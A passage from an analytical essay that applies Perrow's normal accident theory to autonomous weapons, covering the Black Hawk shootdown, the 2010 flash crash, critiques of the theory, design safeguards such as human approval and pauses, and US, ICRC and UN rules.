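Perrow reports that one flight in more than 1,000 went wrong. The count may be as unreliable as his date and place, but it illustrates Borrie's point about long runs without disaster. If every flight had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a shootdown, the chance of completing 1,000 flights without one would still be 37 per cent. A long record of short trips is also very weak evidence of the risk of a trip to Irbil.

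Drift does not explain everything. Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal that kept two controllers from sitting together. Leveson and colleagues doubt this, because controllers normally skipped the handover even when they sat side by side. The fighter pilots' haste also does not look like a slow change of habit. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept, and commanders had reminded pilots to report to the officer on the AWACS. Officials told GAO that discipline was poor and that rivalry with the F-16 pilots had become intense.

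Perrow dismisses the hundreds of remedies that followed as largely irrelevant, which seems too harsh. Within 24 hours, commanders added the helicopters' flight times to the daily orders. This closed one of the gaps that had misled the F-15 pilots, though new habits could still open others.

Autonomous weapons would change drift because fixed software keeps following the original rules while the people around it adapt. An uncrewed fighter programmed to check that every friendly aircraft in the zone used the correct code would have flagged the Black Hawks on each routine trip. It would have exposed the problem years earlier if it had reported the mismatch and held fire, but with permission to attack, the first trip within its range could have ended in a shootdown like the one on the flight to Irbil.

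### Opponents inside the boundary

Everyone in the Black Hawk case was on the same side, so commanders could have gathered them in one room to compare procedures, which opposing forces can't do. As Scharre points out, everyone who runs a nuclear plant wants it to operate safely, whereas an armed force faces opponents who want its weapons to fail. Those opponents may feed the weapons false data or exploit predictable behaviour. They may also set off a harmful sequence of events without meaning to, as in Bracken's account of nuclear alerts that reinforce each other.

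Testing one side alone can miss escalation that arises between the two. Suppose a border force automatically launches eight drones for every ten it detects, and its opponent launches 15 for every ten. The first force looks restrained when tested alone because it always sends fewer drones than it detects. But each full exchange multiplies the number of drones by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, so an initial flight of ten grows to about 62 after ten exchanges. If the opponent launched only 12 for every ten, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the exchange would slowly die out.

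Whether the numbers grow is a matter of complexity, because it depends on a feedback loop whose result neither side can calculate without knowing the other's rule. How fast they grow is a matter of coupling. Ten exchanges of a day each leave time for a telephone call, but ten of five seconds each are over in less than a minute.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in 2021 that untested interactions between autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, Klare takes this as a warning about "emergent behavior", such as a swarm that devises its own tactics. But two forces can escalate a conflict without communicating or inventing anything, as the border forces above do when each follows its rule exactly.

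### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

There is no well-documented case of opposing autonomous weapons escalating in this way. The closest documented parallel is a stock market crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to the regulators' report that Scharre summarises, the crash began when a program took 20 minutes to make a very large sale that would normally have taken several hours. Its users could have set it to take price and time into account, but did not. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices fell rapidly.

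The competing firms had no reason to share their algorithms, so nobody could have tested the programs together beforehand. For those minutes, the separately owned programs behaved as one complex, tightly coupled system.

The cause of the crash is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was significantly responsible for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Independent researchers have pointed to several causes acting together. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the fall worse. The crash therefore shows that competing automated systems can combine in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often they will, or of whether they can do so without someone deliberately exploiting them.

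The comparison with opposing weapons fails in several respects, most importantly because a market has an authority that can stop all traders at once. After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a share if its price falls too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. No such authority exists in a war. A force can program its own weapons to pause, but it may lose the battle if the opponent's weapons continue. Two governments could agree on a pause in advance, but each would have to trust that the other's software would carry it out.

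A fall in share prices can also be reversed, unlike the death of a crew. Traders interact every day, which gives regulators a record to study, whereas opposing weapons may interact for the first time in a crisis.

Markets are more dangerous than opposing weapon networks in one respect, because trading programs all react to the same prices and a sale by one can affect all the others almost immediately. Weapons usually have to detect each other first, and distance, terrain and limited ammunition can end an exchange of fire. On Perrow's checklist, two opposing forces that return fire automatically at close range belong in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant (low confidence, because the evidence comes from markets and hypothetical cases). If the same forces were far apart, or needed human approval to fire, they could belong well below that quadrant.

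### Choosing and stating a boundary

An analyst can always widen the boundary, because every weapon depends on fuel, factories and politicians, but including them all would reveal hidden connections in every system. A wider boundary also doesn't always make a system look more dangerous. In the Black Hawk case, adding the headquarters lowered the coupling.

One workable rule starts with a harmful event and a period of time. The system includes every person, machine or opponent whose actions during that period could cause the event, prevent it or make it worse. If the period is the last few minutes before the Black Hawk shootdown, the system includes the AWACS but not the planners, who could no longer change anything. If the period is three years, it includes the planners too. If an Aegis cruiser shares tracks with other ships, those ships are part of its system. An opponent's automatic weapons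 are also part of the system if they could respond during the period, even when nobody knows how their software works. Not knowing should, however, lower confidence in where the system falls on Perrow's chart.

The analyst should state the event, the period, what the boundary includes and the most important thing it leaves out. Redrawing the boundary one step wider and one step narrower is also worthwhile, as is giving both positions if the quadrant changes. For the Black Hawks, the statement might read: "For a mistaken attack on friendly helicopters, between first radar contact and missile launch, the two F-15s and their AWACS were complex and tightly coupled. This boundary excludes the headquarters, and including them over an ordinary week would make the system loosely coupled."

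## The dispute over placing weapons on the chart

Analysts who draw the same boundary around a weapon can still place it differently on Perrow's chart. Several people who have studied autonomous weapons place them in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant. Critics of normal accident theory doubt that the chart can support such a placement, and some think the theory is wrong.

### The case for the complex, tightly coupled quadrant

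Scharre, Maas and UNIDIR (in a paper that Maas credits to John Borrie) all argue that an autonomous weapon's software, crew, surroundings and opponents can affect one another in more ways than anyone can test, and that the weapon acts faster than people can correct it. If both claims are true, the weapon belongs in the top right corner of the chart. Stephanie Carvin takes the same side in *Normal Autonomous Accidents*.

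Scharre says people control an autonomous system in two ways. They predict what it will do, so they can use it only where it will work, and they correct it when it goes wrong. These two kinds of control correspond closely to Perrow's axes, since complexity makes prediction harder and tight coupling makes correction harder. People would have little control of either kind over a weapon in the top right corner of the chart.

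Testing can't fully restore the ability to predict how these systems will behave. UNIDIR points out that nobody can formally prove what a machine learning system will do, so engineers have to observe it in many situations. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted much more testing before production. An army has no comparable way to practise against a real enemy.

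Maas adds that software contains an average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Leveson estimates that the most modern military aircraft have 15 to 20 million lines, which at Maas's rate would mean between 225,000 and a million errors. But she notes that the Space Shuttle's flight software had extraordinarily few, so it is technically possible to do better than Maas's average. Most errors also do no harm by themselves, though the argument holds if even a few combine badly.

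The three differ about which weapons belong in the corner. Scharre thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings. UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons in general to belong there, but elsewhere in the same paper it says this only of "at least some" of them. Maas writes about AI as a whole and makes two exceptions, neither of which applies in battle: decisions that slow human organisations carry out, such as prison sentences, and fields in which everyone involved wants the system to be safe.

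They also disagree about how much a human can help. Scharre regards a person who must approve each attack as a natural fail-safe, partly because thousands of people are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. UNIDIR doubts that human-machine teams would be enough, because aerospace research shows that more autonomy can increase people's workload and make it harder for them to understand what the machine is doing. Maas warns that a person in the loop may serve mainly to take the blame. The experience of the Patriot crews in 2003 supports UNIDIR and Maas, while the commanders' decision to reject the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial supports Scharre.

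The case for placing autonomous weapons among complex, tightly coupled systems is strongest for networks of learning weapons that face an opponent. It is much weaker for a Harpy, which is tightly coupled but fairly linear. The case also began as a forecast, since Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet.

### Hopkins on loose definitions

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, a comment in *Safety Science*, Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. He also holds that the theory covers very few accidents, is wrong in some crucial respects and has little relevance to policy.

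Writing on autonomous weapons partly supports his complaint about definitions. UNIDIR and Maas associate common-mode connections with the difficulty of telling which component has failed, whereas Perrow meant a component that several others share. UNIDIR also says that machine learning systems tend to be tightly coupled because many consist of a single, largely opaque network. But opacity limits what people can understand, so it belongs on the complexity axis and does not show how fast a failure spreads.

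Even the independence of the axes is disputed. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson write that tightly coupled design leads to interactive complexity. The dam on Perrow's chart is a counterexample, because it is tightly coupled but linear.

Loose definitions make some placements less reliable than others. Under almost any definition, Patriot is more tightly coupled in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode with a crew that checks its targets. Whether a swarm is more complex than a minefield, however, could depend on the definition. The chart is therefore more reliable for comparing two settings of one weapon than for comparing different weapons.

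Hopkins also objects to expanding the theory with ideas about group interests and power, because he thinks these ideas replace the theory. His objection would apply to Sagan's additions. If Hopkins is right, the US Air Force's resistance to extra safety devices in the 1970s is good evidence about organisations but neither supports nor undermines the chart.

### Leveson and colleagues on design

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues say Perrow made an important contribution by identifying complexity and coupling. They object mainly that he places a whole industry at one point on the chart, although engineers can design two nuclear plants, or two drones, with very different levels of complexity and coupling.

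They also say that he merges properties that engineers keep separate. Components can depend on each other's timing, data, commands or physical structure. When a Patriot battery destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003, the standby rule had added a delay, but a launcher's status could still trigger a shot. An engineer who knew only that the battery as a whole was "tight" or "loose" would not know which of those links to change.

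Leveson and colleagues then compare the chart with accident records. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airlines have very few crashes. Mining is much lower on the chart and has always been dangerous. They also cite the high accident rates of refineries and chemical plants as evidence against Perrow's low placement of manufacturing, but this example fails because he plotted chemical plants separately, in the dangerous corner. The comparison is also weak more generally because Perrow's theory predicts system accidents, and many deaths in a mine can come from familiar hazards such as roof falls.

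Dulac and colleagues' criticism of Perrow's pessimism is stronger. Perrow argues that safety measures add complexity, but they say redundancy is the only engineering measure he considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material, separate components or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire. Many of these measures make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, since some protections, such as lifeboats, are useful whatever the cause.

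This is slightly unfair to Perrow, who also recommended modules and redesign. The remaining disagreement is about how much performance such changes sacrifice. Dulac and colleagues think simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals with some loss of function or efficiency. That loss may be acceptable in a factory, but a slower missile defence may fail to intercept its target.

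Nuclear weapons are the best military example of the optimistic view. Leveson attributes the absence of accidental detonations to simple mechanical devices and three principles. Isolation keeps stray energy away from the parts that detonate the weapon, incompatibility requires a signal that would not occur by chance, and inoperability makes the weapon fail safely in a fire or crash. However, the Goldsboro accident of 1961, in which a single switch prevented a detonation, suggests luck also contributed in the early years.

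Her optimism does not extend to AI. She would keep it out of nuclear command systems because nobody can show that it is trustworthy, now or in the foreseeable future. She and the pessimists may therefore agree about the danger of weapons that use machine learning, even though she rejects the theory the pessimists use to place them on the chart.

Leveson also thinks analysts who look only for failures will miss some accidents. She describes a planned test in which a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software on the pilot's aircraft was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly positioned. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot followed instructions and every component worked as designed.

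Perrow's idea of a hidden interaction fits this case well, but his definition of a system accident requires several failures. Autonomous weapons could produce many accidents of this kind because their software is often allowed to change a plan. If so, a strict reading of the theory would understate their risk.

### High reliability theory

High reliability theorists such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts based their case for good organisation on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations, whose safety they attributed to habits such as constant attention to possible failures and respect for experience. Leveson and colleagues reply that these systems were never in the complex, tightly coupled corner of the chart, because controllers keep aircraft well apart and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert them. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a fairly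 high accident rate, and that in war safety has to compete with speed and other goals. UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among operators would be enough for a weapon that works largely without them. Better joint training might have prevented the *Gettysburg* shootdown, so organisation matters, but there is little evidence that it can make a complex, tightly coupled weapon safe.

### Attempts to measure the axes

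In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have inferred some positions on his chart from a rough idea of how often each system had accidents. For example, if air traffic control had few accidents, he might have concluded that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled and then looked for supporting evidence. He suggested using more rigorous concepts to test the scheme on systems he had not charted. Patriot is such a system, but its placement relies partly on evidence from the 2003 shootdowns, so those shootdowns can't also confirm the theory.

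Frederick Wolf tried to avoid this circularity by studying one industry. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) describes a statistical test and notes that very few people had tested the theory since 1984. His *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf treated the availability of resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling, and found that it was related to reliability at the 0.01 significance level. If there were no real relationship, a result at least this strong would occur in about one in 100 such studies.

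This evidence is useful because it compares refineries with one another, which addresses the complaint that Perrow lumps whole industries together. But "validated" is too strong a word for the result. Statistical significance does not show that the effect is large. With 70 refineries, a simple correlation of about 0.3 would just reach this level, and it would account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in reliability. Richer refineries may also have newer equipment and better maintenance, which could improve reliability without loosening coupling.

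John Sammarco worked on a narrower problem, complexity metrics for safety-related software. Such metrics could help compare two versions of a weapon's program, but not place a whole weapon network on the chart, because much of the network's complexity comes from crews, other units and the enemy.

Measuring weapons as Wolf measured refineries would be difficult. Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 are far too few for a similar analysis, and armed forces keep many of their records secret.

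An easier test would be to have independent raters place the same weapons on the chart from the same descriptions. Nobody seems to have published such a test for weapons. Published disagreements about where other systems belong suggest that the raters might not agree well.

| System | One placement | A conflicting placement |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Complex and tight, according to high reliability theorists | Neither complex nor tight, according to Leveson and colleagues |
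| Aircraft carriers in peacetime | Complex and tight, according to high reliability theorists | Relatively simple and loose, according to Dulac and colleagues |
| Spacecraft | Complex and tight, according to Perrow | Loose, according to Leveson and colleagues |
| AI systems | Complex and often tight, according to Maas | Complex but not yet tight, according to Bianchi and colleagues |

Some of these conflicts may arise because the analysts had different examples in mind. Dulac and colleagues, three of whom had two years earlier called spacecraft designs loosely coupled, describe the Space Shuttle as the opposite extreme from carriers and air traffic control. The Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its just over 4,000 critical components. A fair test would therefore have to specify the weapon, its settings and the system boundary.

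It would also have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two analysts each put 16 out of 20 weapons in the complex, tight quadrant, and agree on 14 of the 20 about whether the weapon belongs there. Their 70 per cent agreement is only slightly higher than the 68 per cent they would average if each had picked 16 weapons at random. Analysts who put almost every autonomous weapon in the same quadrant can agree often even if the chart is uninformative.

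### Whether an accident record could refute the theory

Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, because a safe record never rules out a future accident and an analyst can define the system so that a normal accident did or did not occur. They still want people to teach the theory and use it in design, because society keeps building systems as though it were false.

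Their first reason is correct, but a long safe record can still rule out a high accident rate. If the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of 60 years without one would be only 0.2 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance each year, it would be 55 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of one detonation a decade, but very weak evidence against a rate of one a century. Perrow's theory doesn't specify a rate, and Scharre says that analysts often can't predict one. The lack of a rate protects the theory from refutation but also makes it less useful to a commander deciding whether to field a weapon.

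The Black Hawk shootdown illustrates Silvast and Kelman's second reason, because widening the system's boundary made the shootdown look more like a system accident. Analysts can prevent this by setting the boundary before they look at the accidents.

Perrow answers the charge that every accident supports his theory by saying that most do not. He does not class Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as system accidents, even though they are among the most famous disasters of their time. These exclusions support his answer, but they also support Hopkins's complaint that the theory covers very few accidents.

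The exclusions also depend on judgement, because investigators can usually find someone who did not try very hard to play safe. According to Leveson and colleagues, the managers who launched *Challenger* in cold weather relied on a backup seal in case the first failed, but the first seal's failure led to the second's. Perrow expects redundancy to produce this kind of false confidence, so even an accident he excludes can illustrate part of his theory.

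Perrow's exclusions also weaken the case for placing autonomous weapons in the dangerous corner of his chart. UNIDIR uses Chernobyl and the two shuttle losses to show that complex, tightly coupled systems fail despite careful design, and Maas lists both shuttles among the accidents Perrow's theory explains. If Perrow is right about Chernobyl and *Challenger*, they are better evidence of bad management than of failure despite careful design.

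The theory makes one testable claim, that system accidents should be much rarer in linear or loosely coupled systems than in those in the chart's top right corner. To test this for weapons, one group of analysts could place them on the chart without seeing their accident records, while a second group classified the accidents without seeing the placements. If system accidents were just as common among the linear or loosely coupled weapons, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The placements would also be in serious doubt if known software faults explained the accidents better than position on the chart did, as *Machine Failing* argues for Patriot and Aegis.

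Such a test would need many accidents. If system accidents made up 5 to 10 per cent of all accidents with weapons in the corner, as Perrow estimated for nuclear plants, analysts would need between 29 and 59 accidents to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one system accident. Patriot and Aegis had only six well-documented accidents between 1988 and 2024.

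## Design choices and rules that move a system on the chart

Perrow's chart is most reliable for comparing two versions of the same weapon, such as Patriot in different firing modes or the Harpy with different search settings. Designers, commanders and lawmakers have to make this comparison too. The table applies Perrow's checklist to the main choices. Confidence is medium for approval and pauses, and low for the rest.

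| Choice | Effect on coupling | Effect on interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval before firing | Looser, if the operator really checks | More complex: another control and a radio link |
| Limits on area and duration | Little change, though a faulty weapon stops sooner | Slightly more linear: fewer objects and units to meet |
| Recall signal | Looser while the link works | More complex: another signal that can fail |
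| Self-destruct timer | Slightly looser: a fixed end to any fault | Little change |
| Pauses between salvos | Looser, if the crew can see the results | Little change |
| Separate radio and software for different units | Looser between units | More linear, unless the units have to cooperate |
| Narrower target category | Little change | More linear: fewer things match |
| Shared tracking data | Looser if it gives earlier warning, tighter if errors spread | More information, but more connections |

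### Choices that help on one axis and hurt on the other

Human approval can move a weapon down the chart and to the right, loosening its coupling but making it more complex. People get a chance to catch mistakes, but the system also needs a link, a screen and a rule for what the weapon does while it waits. Suppose twenty munitions propose targets at once and one operator spends 20 seconds on each. The last answer arrives after six minutes and 40 seconds, and a vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than four kilometres by then. If a munition loses sight of the launcher it is targeting behind some trees and starts following a lorry, it could hit the lorry using the approval given for the launcher. Designers can make approvals expire after a few seconds, but then a slow radio link could cause correct approvals to expire before they arrive.

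A recall signal has similar drawbacks. An enemy who learned to imitate it could turn back a whole salvo, and a returning munition might surprise friendly troops, as the circling Switchblade did. A self-destruct timer needs no radio, so nobody can jam it, but a timer set for 40 minutes won't stop a munition from diving at the wrong vehicle after ten minutes.

Limits on area work only if the weapon's position estimate is accurate. If jamming shifts that estimate by two kilometres, the boundary shifts by the same distance. A narrower target category makes a weapon easier to predict, but it also helps an enemy who builds decoys.

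Shared tracking data can expose an error or spread it. Suppose each of two radars labels one friendly aircraft in ten as hostile. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same aircraft only one time in 100. If the second radar's computer copies the first one's label, both will be wrong one time in ten. The crew sees two matching reports in either case. Sending the original measurement with its source and age would let the receiving crew tell whether the labels were independent. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's chief AI officer describes "an interoperable network of AI agents" that will give commanders information faster. If those agents all rely on the same few sensors, their agreement will be weak evidence that a target is real.

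Separate software works best when each unit also has its own area. If the units must still divide targets, the program that translates between them becomes a new connection, as it could in the Pentagon's planned "team of teams".

### A salvo of twenty munitions

An invented example shows how several changes combine. A crew launches twenty camera-guided munitions within a minute to search 100 square kilometres for "military vehicles". All twenty use the same target-recognition software. They signal on one radio frequency which vehicles they have selected, so that no two attack the same one. The crew can't view the camera feeds or call the munitions back, and a timer destroys any still flying after 40 minutes.

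The army then makes three changes. An operator has to approve every target, and if a munition gets no answer, it circles until its timer runs out. The crew launches the munitions in four waves of five and checks the results of each wave with a reconnaissance drone before sending the next. The army also narrows the target category from military vehicles to rocket launchers.

| Mark | Before | After |
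|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Present: twenty munitions share the area | Partly: five at a time |
| Common-mode connections | Present: one recogniser and one frequency | Present: the same, plus one operator |
| Interconnected subsystems | Present: one munition's claim changes another's choice | Present: attacks now depend on the operator's link too |
| Limited substitutions | Mostly absent: any munition can replace another | Partly: only a trained operator can approve |
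| Feedback loops | Present: claims alter later claims among 190 pairs | Partly: only ten pairs in each wave |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Absent: nobody controls anything after launch | Present: approval, circling and the timer |
| Indirect information | Present: the crew sees nothing | Partly: the operator sees pictures |
| Limited understanding | Present: many objects resemble military vehicles | Partly: fewer resemble rocket launchers |
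| No delays | Present | Partly: munitions can circle, and the next wave can wait |
| Fixed sequences | Present: search, match, dive | Partly: the crew can redirect a later wave |
| One method | Present: all twenty are already committed | Partly: artillery could replace a later wave |
| Little slack | Present: no munitions in reserve | Partly: fifteen in reserve after the first wave |
| Only designed-in buffers | Present: the timer | Mostly: a pause also leaves time for an unplanned warning |
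| Only designed-in substitutions | Present | Partly: the crew can improvise between waves |

All six signs of tight coupling weaken. Of the eight marks of complexity, four weaken, two strengthen and two stay about the same. The salvo therefore moves from the top of the chart to near the middle of the coupling axis (medium confidence). It stays right of the middle on the complexity axis and moves left only slightly, if at all (low confidence).

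The changes also reduce the harm from a shared flaw. Suppose that on one day in ten, the light causes every munition's recogniser to select a civilian vehicle. The original salvo then averages two wrong strikes per day of use. If the crew launches in waves instead, it sees the damage and stops after five munitions, so the average falls to 0.5. It falls to 0.1 if the operator also rejects four in five wrong targets, and to 0.05 if the narrower category also halves the number of days when the recogniser fails.

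These figures assume the operator notices what the recogniser missed. An operator who approves everything would bring the average back to 0.25, but the pauses would still limit a bad day to five wrong strikes. The pauses are the more dependable safeguard because they do not rely on anyone judging a picture correctly in 20 seconds.

Giving each munition its own strip of ground to search would move the salvo further left, because the munitions would not need to exchange claims and one munition's error could no longer redirect the rest. But some munitions might circle over empty fields while some launchers went untouched.

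### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on these choices is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires testing, training and procedures that give enough confidence that a weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) points out that the 2023 edition added the area limit to the original time limit. The edition also softened the requirement from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence".

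In Perrow's terms, stopping by default is a designed-in buffer. The limits on time and area work like the Harpy's search settings, and they are only as strict as the commander makes them. A commander who intends a search of 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours has set a very loose limit. The directive also addresses complexity by requiring weapons to work against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.

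The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless an exception applies. A substantially changed system needs another review, which could catch a harmful connection created by retraining if officials count the retraining as a substantial change. An army that retrains a recogniser every few weeks would have a strong incentive not to count it. According to a 2019 congressional report quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch also criticises the secrecy around the review. The 2023 edition of the department's policy still allows some waivers.

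On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill that would put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

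Parts of the memorandum would move weapons in different directions on the chart. It calls for diverse suppliers, which should reduce common-mode connections. It also calls for making the same AI technologies available for several missions where possible, which could increase those connections. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is close to what Perrow would call slack. It also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This removes an outside connection that could fail or be misused, but it could also delay a company in switching off a faulty program.

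### The Red Cross limits and naval mines

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed stricter limits since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. Users would also have to limit the duration, area and scale of an attack, and be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

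*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports the ICRC's concern that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and hard to limit, which again corresponds to complexity and tight coupling. The ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore exclude systems at the far right of the chart, and the requirement for supervision would exclude many of those at the top.

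But the ICRC's proposals protect people for reasons unrelated to accidents. The ICRC would ban the SGR-A1 sentry gun in automatic mode because it targets people, even though the system is fairly linear. A Harpy aimed at military radars far from any town might remain legal if its operator could recall it, although it is just as tightly coupled once it dives.

The Hague Convention of 1907 has a comparable rule for naval mines. A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it misses. A mine drifting at two knots would travel about 3.7 kilometres in the hour allowed, but more than 600 if it stayed live for a week.

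The rule is a designed-in buffer against one kind of failure, a mine in the wrong place. It doesn't stop an anchored mine from detecting a ship as designed and sinking the wrong one. The convention's wording covers contact mines but not mines like the CAPTOR, which detects its target by sound. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of naval law by experts, extends the principle to mines in general.

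Applied to loitering munitions, the same principle would disarm any munition that lost its radio link. An enemy could then defeat a whole salvo by jamming it, and armies removed the link from some drones because of jamming. Minesweepers can exploit the mine rule in a similar way by cutting mooring cables, yet many states accepted it. But a mine stays anchored most of the time, whereas drones over Ukraine face jamming on many flights. Jamming can't stop a clock, so a rule based on elapsed time or distance would suit drones better.

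### The Geneva text and the review conference

Governments have discussed wider rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to a UN transcript, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on 5 September 2026, based on a draft its chair proposed in 2024. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted the text, which was not yet public.

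An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". If the final wording is similar, lawyers could treat a drone and its targeting software as one system, even if they are in different places. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explicitly argues for this, because software that combines sensor data and selects targets now makes decisions that the weapon or its crew used to make. A rule that covered only the drone would not cover the shared label that helped to destroy the Switchblade.

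The agreement created no binding limits. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye said it was ready to join on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

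The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The talks do not currently require any army to change the settings of its weapons.

The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years should clarify which weapons international law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. It will be hard to base that distinction on unpredictability if analysts can't agree on how complex a swarm is. Limits in hours and square kilometres are easier to write down and to check in an order, but two weapons that obey the same limits can still be far apart on the chart.

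### The cost in speed

The military objection to buffers is that each one takes time, and an enemy may not accept the same limit. NDTV reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

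The invented salvo shows that this disadvantage can be large. Suppose each wave takes 15 minutes to arrive and attack, and the crew spends ten minutes checking the results before launching the next. The original salvo finishes in 15 minutes, while the four waves take 90. A launcher that drives away after half an hour would face five munitions instead of twenty. Air defences add to the disadvantage. If the enemy can shoot down four munitions before reloading, and reloads during each pause, sixteen of the twenty get through in the original salvo but only four in the waves, one from each.

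No authority can pause both sides in a battle the way circuit breakers pause trading on a stock exchange, and a government that had promised to require human approval would have a reason to break that promise if it were losing. A single rule for all weapons would also be unwise, because requiring approval for every shot could leave a ship defenceless against a salvo of missiles, while an attack on parked vehicles can often wait for approval.

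The objection that safeguards slow an attack applies mainly to human approval and pauses. A narrower target category, separate software for different units and a self-destruct timer hardly slow an attack, so an army could adopt them without waiting for its enemies to do the same. Most of these measures reduce complexity or limit the damage but leave the weapon tightly coupled, so they can't replace a human check where civilians or friendly troops are nearby.

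Removing buffers can also help an enemy. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to kill friendly troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger, but gave no example of such an attempt.
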